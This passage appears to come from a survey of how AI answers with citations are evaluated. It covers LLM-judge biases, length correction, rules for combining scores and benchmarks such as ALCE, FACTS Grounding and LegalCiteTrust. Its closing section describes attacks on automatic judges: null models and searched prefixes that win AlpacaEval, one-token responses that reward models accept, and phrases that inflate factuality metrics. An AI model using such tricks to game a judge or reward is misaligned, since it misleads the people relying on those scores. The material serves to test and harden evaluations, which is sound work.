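A language model labeled each citation in about 800 of the conversations as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim it was attached to. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. With either coefficient, an answer that is one unit ahead of an otherwise equal one wins about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

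*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. It collected 20,832 votes, and its core voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
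| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (with contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The researchers' votes went against badly attributed citations about as strongly as they favored good ones.

Expertise is the obvious explanation. A researcher who asks about a familiar field may recognize at once that a cited paper is about something else. The general public would have to open the link and read the page. Even then, the mismatches in Search Arena were often hard to spot, since some sources were on a related subject and some claims departed only slightly from the source.

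But the two sites also differ in how the models got their sources. Zhao and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same 30 passages. In Search Arena, the models ran their own searches, and a version of Perplexity's model that used more search results won more often than one that used fewer (63.9% against 57.6%). Answers that draw on more search results also tend to cite more pages. A high citation count may therefore have reflected a better search, and voters could have preferred those answers without caring about the citations.

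SciArena also counts irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so a strong dislike of contradictions could explain part of its negative coefficient. Both analyses are correlational and use labels from language models, so it is safer to conclude that ordinary voters do not reliably penalize irrelevant citations than that they like them.

### More sources, fewer citations

An analysis from August 2026 shows how much the controls matter. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took 12,249 SciArena comparisons with a clear winner and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measure diversity by entropy,

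$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Four citations to four papers have a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper have a diversity of 0. The analysis also holds constant the length of the answers, the age of their sources and how much each answer says that the other doesn't.

Researchers preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. SciArena's original analysis had found a slight preference for more citations. The two results are compatible because an answer with more citations usually cites more papers. When diversity is held constant, the extra citations mostly repeat sources, so they clutter the answer and add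 no evidence.

Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their study does not test the finding that researchers penalize bad attribution. They found the same preferences on ResearchQA, a set of 169 comparisons judged by annotators with PhD-level expertise, and also found that answers lost 10.1 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Even experts' preferences varied between collections, as longer answers had a large advantage on ResearchQA (21.4 points) but no significant one on SciArena.

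Four LLM judges made the same comparisons without access to the sources. On SciArena, all four favored diverse citations about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. Extra citations lowered an answer's chances by 12.8 points with Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to judge answers, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen. Gemma and Qwen, unlike Skywork, strongly favored long answers.

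Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists of ResearchQA answers to see what the judges noticed. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the years lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the links, so that titles led to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. Yet a wrong link is worse for readers than a wrong year because it prevents them from checking the claim.

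LLM judges are also imperfect substitutes for expert voters. The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the original voter 82% of the time.

### When one impression colors every score

When an LLM judge is asked to score several qualities separately, its scores may all reflect the same overall opinion. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for this by damaging texts in one respect at a time. In one example, a summary says that Josh wants a tablet and that his friend Brian recommends brands other than Apple. An altered version says that Apple is the best brand. The new sentence misrepresents the source but is still fluent, so only the accuracy scores should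 fall.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, on a five-point scale.

| Change to the text | Fluency | Grammar | Not contradicting the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant wording | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| A conflicting fact | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

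A false statement lowered the fluency score 14 times as much as redundant wording did, even though the instructions defined fluent text as free of repetition. Human annotators often overlooked the redundancy too. Deleting a sentence, which makes a summary less informative, had almost no effect on any score.

More detailed definitions changed little, and telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better at noticing the damage but let it affect unrelated scores more. Newer judges may do better than these old models, but the experiment shows that a score labeled "fluency" may reflect other qualities of an answer.

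In the human version of this problem, which psychologists call the halo effect, a rater forms one general impression and lets it influence every score. Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore estimated how strongly a judge's scores remained correlated after allowing for each essay's quality. The study covered 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays, with hypotheses registered in advance.

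Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges had more halo than trained human raters, but it compared scores from different exams. A later check with the same essays and criteria suggested the opposite. On one set of essays, the judges' remaining correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open. In a test of six cheaper judges, asking for each score in a separate request reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

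### Why correlated errors weaken the defense

Suppose an evaluator uses three scores to catch a trick, and each misses it one time in five. If the misses are independent, all three scores miss the trick in $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of cases. If a single favorable impression decides all three scores, they all miss it in 20% of cases.

Ordinary noise follows a similar rule. If $n$ scores have errors of equal variance $s^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

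$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

With three scores and a correlation of 0.5, the result is $\frac{2}{3}s^2$, so the three are worth only one and a half independent scores.

Using a different judge for each dimension helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the same mistake, compared with about half expected if the errors were independent. The judges also agreed more with one another than with human raters on all seven sets of graded ratings. Some of this agreement may come from unreliable human labels or from a shared, stricter reading of the scale, since the LLM judges and Jev usually gave lower ratings than people did.

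Choosing judges from different model families adds some variety. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that judges disagree 2.17 times as much across families as within them, so a panel drawn from one family is less independent than its size suggests. Including measures that work in different ways is sounder. An entailment model has its own flaws, but it receives only the statement and its source, so a confident tone elsewhere in the answer can't influence it.

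### Correcting for length and style

Length affects so many judgments that evaluators often try to remove its effect. One method uses the extended Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the weight of length along with the models' strengths, then ranks the models by strength alone. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are one unit longer on the normalized scale. Subtracting Search Arena's length coefficient of 0.33 leaves 0.08, or a 52% chance of winning, so most of A's lead disappears.

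It is unclear whether a ranking should remove the advantage of longer answers. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and the formula can't distinguish useful detail from padding. The effect of length also varies by question. Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of only 0.16 on simple factual questions, less than half the overall figure, so a single correction would penalize long answers to those questions too heavily. The method also corrects only for the features it includes, so developers who know that a ranking discounts length can still gain from extra citations or a more confident tone.

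Another approach is to make the answers look alike before anyone judges them. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another model remove leftover formatting, such as bold type and bullet points. This probably contributed to SciArena's smaller length effect, although the expert voters may have too. The effect remained, however, and a model that rewrites answers could accidentally change their content.

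Telling an LLM judge to ignore length is the simplest remedy for length bias, but it seems to do very little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, each judge kept at least 97% of its verdicts. Training a judge may work better, since Skywork showed no significant preference for long answers, though Skywork also had the strongest aversion to extra citations.

Agreement with human labels is not enough to show that a correction has worked. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality in question could still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A more direct test is to pad an answer without adding information, or to remove a fact without changing its length, and see which change moves the score.

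## Combining the scores

An evaluator who scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately has to combine the scores to rank systems. The rule for combining them can determine whether a system that games a metric ranks first. These rules differ mainly in compensation, or how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a failure on another.

### The rules

Suppose a system has $n$ scores, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each between 0 and 1. An evaluator who publishes them all leaves readers to decide how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. The table lists the usual ways to combine the scores into one number.

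| Rule | Formula | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where the weights add up to 1 | Full, at a fixed rate |
| Geometric mean | $(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}$ | Partial, and harder the lower the weak score is |
| Harmonic mean | $n / \sum_i (1/x_i)$ | Less than the geometric mean |
| Minimum | $\min_i x_i$ | None |
| Gate | $x_1$ if $x_2 \ge t$, otherwise 0 | None below the threshold $t$ |

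The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as the plain product of their scores, because taking the root only returns the result to the original scale. A gate is a condition that an answer must meet before its other scores count. How far the answer exceeds the gate's threshold does not affect the combined score.

To compare the first four rules, suppose a system has a correctness of 0.2 and a citation recall of 0.8, and its correctness falls by 0.001. Under the plain mean, citation recall has to rise by 0.001 to make up for the loss. Under the geometric mean, it has to rise by about 0.004, because that rule responds to proportional changes and citation recall is four times as high as correctness. Under the harmonic mean, it has to rise by about 0.016, because the ratio is squared. Under the minimum, no rise in citation recall is enough.

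### The rules applied to ALCE's cheats

Gao and colleagues report ALCE's scores separately, so the combined scores below are a new calculation from their ASQA results for ChatGPT and the two cheats that copy from the top search result. All three dimensions have equal weight.

| | ChatGPT | First two sentences | Whole top passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.208 |
| Correctness | 0.404 | 0.189 | 0.351 |
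| Citation recall | 0.736 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| **Mean** | 0.602 | 0.616 | 0.518 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 0.562 | 0.385 | 0.346 |
| **Minimum** | 0.404 | 0.189 | 0.208 |

The plain mean ranks a cheat, the two-sentence copy, first. The copy scores 0.215 lower than ChatGPT in correctness but 0.251 higher in citation recall, and the mean weights the two equally. The other three rules put ChatGPT first by a clear margin. Under the geometric mean, the copy's correctness would limit its overall score to 0.574 even with perfect fluency and citations, which is still below ChatGPT's score.

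The minimum ranks the two cheats in the opposite order from the other rules because it uses only the worst score. Most improvements and most damage therefore leave it unchanged. For example, ChatGPT's fluency score could fall from 0.666 to 0.404 without changing its minimum.

Gates can remove both cheats, but only with the right thresholds. Requiring a fluency of at least 0.5 excludes the whole passage but leaves the two-sentence copy, which beats ChatGPT on the mean of correctness and citation recall, 0.588 to 0.570. A second gate, requiring a correctness of at least 0.3, excludes that copy too. Such thresholds are easy to choose after seeing the results, but they may not suit other questions. On ELI5, ChatGPT's correctness is only 0.12, so the second gate would reject it.

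### Choosing the weights

Changing the weights is the obvious way to repair the mean. With weights $w_f$, $w_c$ and $w_r$ for fluency, correctness and citation recall, ChatGPT beats the two-sentence copy only if

$$0.215\,w_c > 0.251\,w_r + 0.006\,w_f.$$

Equal weights fail this test, but weights of 0.4 for correctness and 0.3 for each of the others pass it. With those weights, ChatGPT wins by 0.582 to 0.573.

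This fix counters one cheat but helps another, copying a whole passage. That cheat scores higher with better search, and the best passage, chosen using the answer key, contains 63.8% of the expected answers. If that passage had the same fluency and citation recall as the ordinary copied one, it would score 0.616 with the new weights and beat ChatGPT. Its geometric mean would be only 0.509 because its fluency is low.

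No rule for combining scores can make up for a dimension that the evaluator has left out. Many users of ALCE drop fluency, and the whole copied passage then has an arithmetic mean of 0.673, against 0.570 for ChatGPT. The passage also has the higher geometric mean, 0.591 to 0.545. ChatGPT still has the higher harmonic mean, but only by 0.522 to 0.519. An evaluator using a weighted arithmetic mean would have to give correctness almost five times the weight of citation recall to put ChatGPT ahead.

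### What a product still allows

Multiplying scores limits how much a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another, but doesn't prevent it. If ChatGPT's citation recall rose to 0.987 and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would rise from 0.583 to 0.643. Its correctness could then fall from 0.404 to 0.301, a loss of a quarter of its correct answers, before the combined score dropped back to 0.583. Some of this offsetting is reasonable because better citations are worth something. But the combined score rises just as much if the system raises its citation recall by adding well-sourced restatements of the question.

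A product is also very sensitive to zeros. ALCE's citation recall for a one-sentence answer is either 0 or 1, and a 0 makes the product 0, however good the answer is. In Gao and colleagues' comparison with human judgments, people agreed with 84.2% of ALCE's findings that a statement lacked support, so nearly one in six was wrong. The same error would lower the plain mean by only a third of a point.

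Evaluators can soften the effect by replacing every 0 with a small positive number, but the result depends heavily on which number they choose. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 has a geometric mean of 0.42 if the zero becomes 0.1, and 0.19 if it becomes 0.01.

Averaging the scores over many answers before multiplying avoids most zeros, but it can hide a serious failure. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct but have no valid citations, and the other half are wrong but have perfect citations. Its average correctness and citation recall are both 0.5, and so is their geometric mean, although no answer is both correct and well sourced. Multiplying the scores for each answer before averaging gives 0. MAUVE can't be included in a per-answer product because it scores only whole sets of texts.

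### LegalCiteTrust multiplies by trust

*LegalCiteTrust*, the benchmark of Chinese legal research reports by Li and colleagues, uses both addition and multiplication:

$$\text{Final} = (\text{Coverage} + \text{Support}) \times \text{Trust}.$$

Coverage measures how fully a report discusses the required points, and Support measures how much legal authority it supplies. Each ranges from 0 to 1, so the final score can reach 2.

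The benchmark scores each citation in a report separately for existence ($E$), faithful description ($F$) and applicability ($A$). Trust is the average of $E \times F \times A$ over the report's citations. A citation to a real law that is still in force has $E = 1$. If the report leaves out a key condition, $F$ is 0.5, and if it also draws too broad a conclusion from the law, $A$ is 0.5. The citation then scores 0.25. A citation to an invented law scores 0 however well the report describes the law.

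Li and colleagues include Coverage and Support to keep a system from getting a high score with a short report that cites almost nothing. They multiply by Trust to penalize a report that looks thorough only because of unreliable citations.

| System | Coverage | Support | Trust | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli_DR | 0.920 | 0.300 | 0.806 | 0.982 |
| GPT-5 | 0.953 | 0.190 | 0.858 | 0.978 |
| Qwen_DR | 0.842 | 0.402 | 0.716 | 0.886 |
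| Farui | 0.396 | 0.030 | 0.913 | 0.384 |

Farui's final score is by far the lowest of the seven systems despite its high Trust, as the designers intended. But a plain mean of the three parts would also put Farui last, at 0.45, with the others at 0.65 or above. Multiplying the parts mainly widens the gap, so Farui's result is not strong evidence for multiplying them instead of averaging.

The formula is weaker against a report that cites nothing. Such a report has a Trust of 1, because Li and colleagues intend Trust to describe only the citations that are present and Support to account for the missing ones. But Support is added to Coverage, so high Coverage can make up for a lack of Support. A report with GPT-5's coverage and no legal citations would score $(0.953 + 0) \times 1 = 0.953$, only 0.025 less than GPT-5 and more than Qwen_DR, which supplied the most legal evidence. Requiring a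 minimum Support score would prevent this.

Compensation also occurs when a system gets better tools. Adding case search to a Qwen model that could already search statutes raised its Support from 0.343 to 0.486 and lowered its Trust from 0.795 to 0.743. The final score rose from 0.972 to 1.033 because the sum in brackets grew by about 13% while Trust fell by less than 7%. Some lawyers would accept that trade, but one who has to rely on every citation might not. When Li and colleagues had a model revise these reports using the verdicts on each citation, Trust rose to 0.888 and the final score to 1.171, although Support fell to 0.422.

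### Dr. Bench and a factor that hardly matters

*DR. BENCH* (2025) has research agents write reports on 214 tasks and multiplies three terms:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \text{Quality} \times (1 - \text{Drift}) \times \text{Boost}.$$

An LLM judge scores Quality, basing half the score on criteria that experts wrote for the task and half on general criteria for good reports. Drift rises when a report omits keywords that the experts expected or includes keywords that suggest it is off topic. Boost rises when a report cites pages that the experts listed as trustworthy, with some credit for other pages on the same websites.

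Because the scores are multiplied, high Drift can lower the rank of a model with high Quality. Kimi K2 had the highest Quality of 13 models, 0.671, but ranked fourth because its focus term, $1 - \text{Drift}$, was only 0.467. Qwen's research agent ranked first with a Quality of 0.635 and a focus term of 0.525.

Boost has much less effect. The designers limited it to a range from 1 to 1.2 so that a report with few of the listed sources would not lose its whole score. A report with none of them can therefore score at most 17% lower than an otherwise equal report with all of them. In practice the models' average Boosts ranged only from 1.003 to 1.038, and GPT-5, which had the highest, came eighth. Because the scores are multiplied, their effect depends on the ratios between models. The best model's Quality was 68% higher than the worst one's, while the best Boost was less than 4% higher than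 the worst.

The limit solves the problem of noisy zeros, which can occur when a good report cites reliable pages that the experts did not list. But it also means bad sourcing can lower the score only slightly. Someone who reads only the formula would probably assume the three terms matter about equally.

### The eligibility gate in FACTS Grounding

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) require a response to pass a check before it can receive a factuality score. Each task gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks it, for example, to summarize the document or answer a question about it, using only that document. LLM judges then decide whether the document supports the response. If any claim is unsupported, the whole response counts as inaccurate, so its score is effectively the minimum over its claims.

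This rule rewards vagueness. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports that sentence, but it doesn't give any reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether each response adequately addresses the request. A response that doesn't is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every claim in it.

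The gate lowered the nine models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The other seven models kept their positions. The two leaders' scores were so close that their switch in rank is within the margin of error, about 1.8 points for each model.

A small effect could mean that few responses dodged the request or that the gate missed many that did, and missed cases are probably part of the reason. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 human-labeled responses. The reported error rates fit the small number of disqualifications only if read to mean that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible responses. On that reading, the gate would have caught at most 19% of the ineligible responses in that test, because it disqualifies a response only when all three judges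 reject it.

Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only if every judge rejected it, to filter out the worst responses while keeping the benchmark focused on factual support. This rule also protects good responses, because each judge wrongly rejected between 5% and 16% of the eligible ones, and more of those would have scored zero if a single rejection were enough. An evaluator choosing between a strict and a lenient gate needs to know how often each rejects good responses and how often each accepts bad ones.

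The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, appeared in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes it as keeping the same prompts and approach to ineligible responses, but revising the prompt for the factuality judges and using two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. GPT-5.2 led the test in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko. The 2025 measurements of the gate do not apply to this version because both the judges and the models have changed.

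### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

Two dimensions with the same weight can have very different effects on a ranking. Gao and colleagues ran ChatGPT on ASQA in seven ways, for example with summaries instead of full passages. Correctness ranged from 32.4 to 43.3, a spread of 10.9 points, and citation recall from 26.7 to 84.8, a spread of 58.1. In an equally weighted mean, differences in citation recall therefore move the result about five times as much as differences in correctness. The version that selected its answers by citation recall had the highest mean but ranked fourth on correctness.

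A common remedy is to rescale each dimension so that the lowest system gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Applied to ChatGPT and ALCE's two cheats, this puts ChatGPT first, at 0.662 against 0.658 for the two-sentence copy. But the ranking then depends on which other systems are included. Suppose someone enters a third cheat that copies an irrelevant passage. It contains none of the expected answers, and its fluency and citation recall fall between the lowest and highest scores already in the table. This entry could not win, but it extends the correctness range down to 0, which lifts the two-sentence copy to 0.814 and puts it ahead of ChatGPT, still at 0.662. Fixing each dimension's scale in advance prevents this.

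The same problem occurs among the criteria of a rubric. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure how strongly a judge's scores respond to each criterion. Let $m_k$ be the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that really meet it, and $u_k$ the average for answers that do not. The criterion's gain is then

$$g_k = m_k - u_k,$$

the number of points that the judge adds, on average, when an answer meets the criterion. If the criterion has a weight of $w_k$, its effective weight is $w_k g_k$. Judges are more decisive about some criteria than others, so the gains differ.

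Suppose a rubric for the question about autumn leaves has three criteria with equal weight. The judge's scores separate answers sharply on whether they cite a source, with a gain of 0.8, and weakly on whether they explain the role of chlorophyll and of shorter days, with a gain of 0.2 each. Answer A gives both explanations but cites no source, so it earns $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ points above the baseline. Answer B only cites a source and earns 0.8. B therefore scores higher, even though it meets one criterion and A meets two.

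Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts, $B + G + E$. $B$ is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain, $G$ is the effect of the unequal gains, and $E$ is the remaining error in the judge's scores. In the example, the average gain is 0.4 and answer A meets one more of the three criteria than answer B, so $B = 0.4/3$, or 0.13. The gains on answer A's two criteria are each 0.2 below the average, and the gain on answer B's criterion is 0.4 above it, so $G = (-0.2 - 0.2 - 0.4)/3$, or −0.27. The total is −0.13, which wrongly puts answer B ahead.

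In a test of this effect, Mistral-7B judged pairs of answers on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion. Its scores put the pair in the right order 99.00% of the time when the unequal gains favored the answer that met more criteria, and 86.44% of the time when they worked against that answer.

Equalizing the gains mostly made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion to the same gain, which an evaluator normally could not do. The share of groups of answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on PointRubric and from 14.87% to 12.39% on a second dataset. One reason is that rescaling can amplify noise. Rescaling a gain of 0.2 to 1 multiplies the errors in that criterion's scores by five, and a judge with a small gain often can't tell whether the answer meets the criterion.

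Their alternative limits how far any criterion can separate two answers. For each group of answers, it estimates a typical low and a typical high score and limits scores to that range, so that one extreme verdict cannot outweigh several moderate ones. It ranked answers better than the other methods they compared. However, they count an answer as better if it meets more criteria, which assumes that all criteria matter equally. If a citation matters more than an explanation, an evaluator should give it more weight explicitly and not rely on the judge's confidence to do so.

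### Separate scores or a ranking

The case for publishing separate scores is that a single number hides the reasons behind it. A mean of 0.616 doesn't show that the two-sentence copy leaves out four-fifths of the expected answers. Separate scores also help developers see what to repair. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert reports, scores seven dimensions using 101 fixed criteria so that results can show where each system is strong or weak. It also combines the seven scores into an overall one.

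Different users also need different trade-offs. A lawyer may want to set a minimum score for citation quality, while someone planning a holiday may care more about a complete answer. One set of weights cannot suit both, but each can apply their own rule if the scores are available separately.

The argument for combining scores is that users need a ranking. Someone choosing an assistant has to pick one, as does a developer deciding which of twenty versions to release. Separate scores often don't settle the choice. Without weights, an evaluator can rule out a system only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. That test rules out none of the three ALCE systems, because ChatGPT is best on correctness, the whole passage on citations and the two-sentence copy on fluency. Readers would have to know already that a correctness score of 0.189 is unacceptable,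 because the table doesn't show which scores are acceptable.

Other people can calculate an overall score even if a benchmark's designers don't provide one. HELMET, for example, averages ALCE's correctness and citation scores. Averaging correctness and citation recall is one of the rules that rank the whole copied passage above ChatGPT. Designers usually know a benchmark's weaknesses better than later users do, so they have good reason to recommend a rule themselves.

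Most of these benchmarks publish both a combined score and separate scores. Google DeepMind (2025) lists an overall FACTS score for 15 models alongside their scores on its four tests, including Grounding. *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of very long research reports, ranks by a weighted average of coverage, logical consistency, usefulness and objectivity. It reports citation health, which measures whether a report relies too heavily on one source, as a separate diagnostic. Developers can't improve their ranking by gaming citation health, which helps keep it informative, but the ranking also doesn't penalize a report that takes most of its citations from a single source.

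An evaluator who publishes a ranking should choose the rule for combining scores before seeing the results, then check whether other reasonable rules give the same order. In the comparison above, ChatGPT ranks ahead of ALCE's cheats under three of the four means and minimums. The evaluator should also report how uncertain the scores are. Li and colleagues resampled their 72 tasks and found a final score of 0.982 for Deli_DR (95% interval 0.924 to 1.040) and 0.959 for fourth-placed DeepSeek (0.895 to 1.022). These intervals overlap so much that a different set of tasks could easily change the order of the top four systems.

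## Testing an evaluation with deliberate cheats

An evaluator who has chosen the dimensions, the measures and the rule for combining them should attack the result before relying on it. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale with their two copied passages. A fuller check has four steps:

1. Score answers that ought to lose, such as an empty one.
2. Edit ordinary answers in ways that should not raise their scores.
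3. Select hard on the score, then ask people whether the selected answers are better.
4. Replace one part of the evaluation, such as the judge, and see whether the ranking holds.

### Answers that should lose

The simplest cheat is to do nothing, and it works surprisingly well on τ-bench, which tests how AI agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains required text. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the right outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing achieves it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. A real agent's 50% on the airline tasks is therefore much less impressive than it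 looks. Requiring the agent to refuse and give the correct reason would remove most of these unearned passes.

An LLM judge can also fail on empty answers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical answers and allowed ties, so any other verdict was an error. Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of ordinary text, but named a winner for all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of blank spaces. The pooled error rate of 67% does not show that every error came from the empty and blank pairs. Each of those two sets repeated a single prompt 40 times, so the result is closer to two errors than to 80. An evaluator should test empty answers separately, or give them a zero before they reach the judge.

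A constant answer tests whether the judge relates the answer to the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", programs that give the same reply to everything, to three chatbot benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. In one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each reply with a reference model's reply to the same instruction. Null models that praised themselves or asked to win won less than 1% of the time. One that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that the judge could no longer tell which text was the answer, won 76.8% of the time. Adding a prefix found by automatic search raised this to 86.5%.

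| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented the cheat, because the search used a different, public set of instructions. The reply was short, so AlpacaEval's adjustment for length raised its win rate above the unadjusted 76.9%.

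Zheng and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. One was to keep the judge's real instructions private and publish only reworded versions. A null model tuned on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of the time when Llama-3-8B judged it using the real ones. The other was a filter for improbable text, set just loosely enough to accept everything the reference model had written, but it let through the reply that won 76.8% of the time.

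Judges given a correct answer should be harder to fool, since they only have to check whether the response matches it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges with ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:". The table shows how often the judges accepted them as correct on one set of factual and commonsense questions.

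| Judge | Average over ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped, and so did retraining the judge. Asking it to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help. For the retraining, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They made sure that none of the ten test responses was among the fragments, so the result is evidence of more than memorization. The retrained judge also agreed closely with human verdicts on real answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected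 for chance) of 0.90. On another set of questions, however, a larger version of the retrained judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time.

A test of this kind needs a baseline without the trick. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used LMUnit-70B as a judge to rate 100 answers that a benchmark had labeled as inferior. With adversarial text inserted, 80.9% of the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5. But 37.7% had scored that high before the attack, so the attack raised the share by 43.2 percentage points. Some of the high scores before the attack may have been fair, since an answer can lose a comparison and still be decent.

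The other cheats for this step target particular measures. A copied passage tests whether the evaluation scores anything besides citation quality, a one-line answer tests recall, and a long, true digression tests relevance, which F1@K does not measure.

### Making sure that good answers can still win

An evaluation that rejects everything would catch every cheat, so Usami and colleagues paired their test of identical answers with a test of useful judgment. For each of 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public test for judges, they showed the judge two copies of a good answer and, separately, the good answer beside a worse one of similar length. They required in advance that the judge prefer a duplicate less than 5% of the time and that the lower confidence bound on its rate of picking the good answer be at least 75%.

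Two Qwen judges never preferred a duplicate, whether their instructions were neutral or strict. With neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B picked the good answer 82.4% of the time and passed. With strict instructions, it did so only 58.8% of the time, with ties counted as misses, and failed. A test that used only duplicates would have given it a perfect score in both cases.

Overall results can also hide a weakness on one type of question. In a later test on 485 questions, another Qwen judge met both conditions, but under strict instructions it picked the good answer in only 58 of the 154 questions about following precise instructions. This makes it unsuitable for evaluations made up mostly of such questions.

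Identical answers are also the easiest ties to recognize. In LFQA-E, the benchmark of long answers, Fan and colleagues tested seven language models on pairs of different answers that human annotators had called equally good. GPT-4o did best, but it declared a tie for only 9.2% of the English pairs and 14.6% of the Chinese pairs.

### Edits that should not raise the score

A measure that rejects entirely fake answers may still give extra credit for meaningless additions to real ones. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this on six measures of whether a document supports its summary. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries and used them to choose the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document, then scored each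 on its own and at the end of real summaries.

For comparison, they used summaries whose factual errors human annotators had corrected with as few changes as possible. A good measure's score should change with the corrections but not with the phrases.

| Measure | How it works | Contentless phrases | Factual corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | Entailment model | Score rises | No gain |
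| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Models trained for evaluation | Score rises | Score rises |
| QuestEval | Generates and answers questions | Not among the inflated measures | No meaningful gain |
| ChatGPT-DA | GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt | Almost no effect | Score rises |

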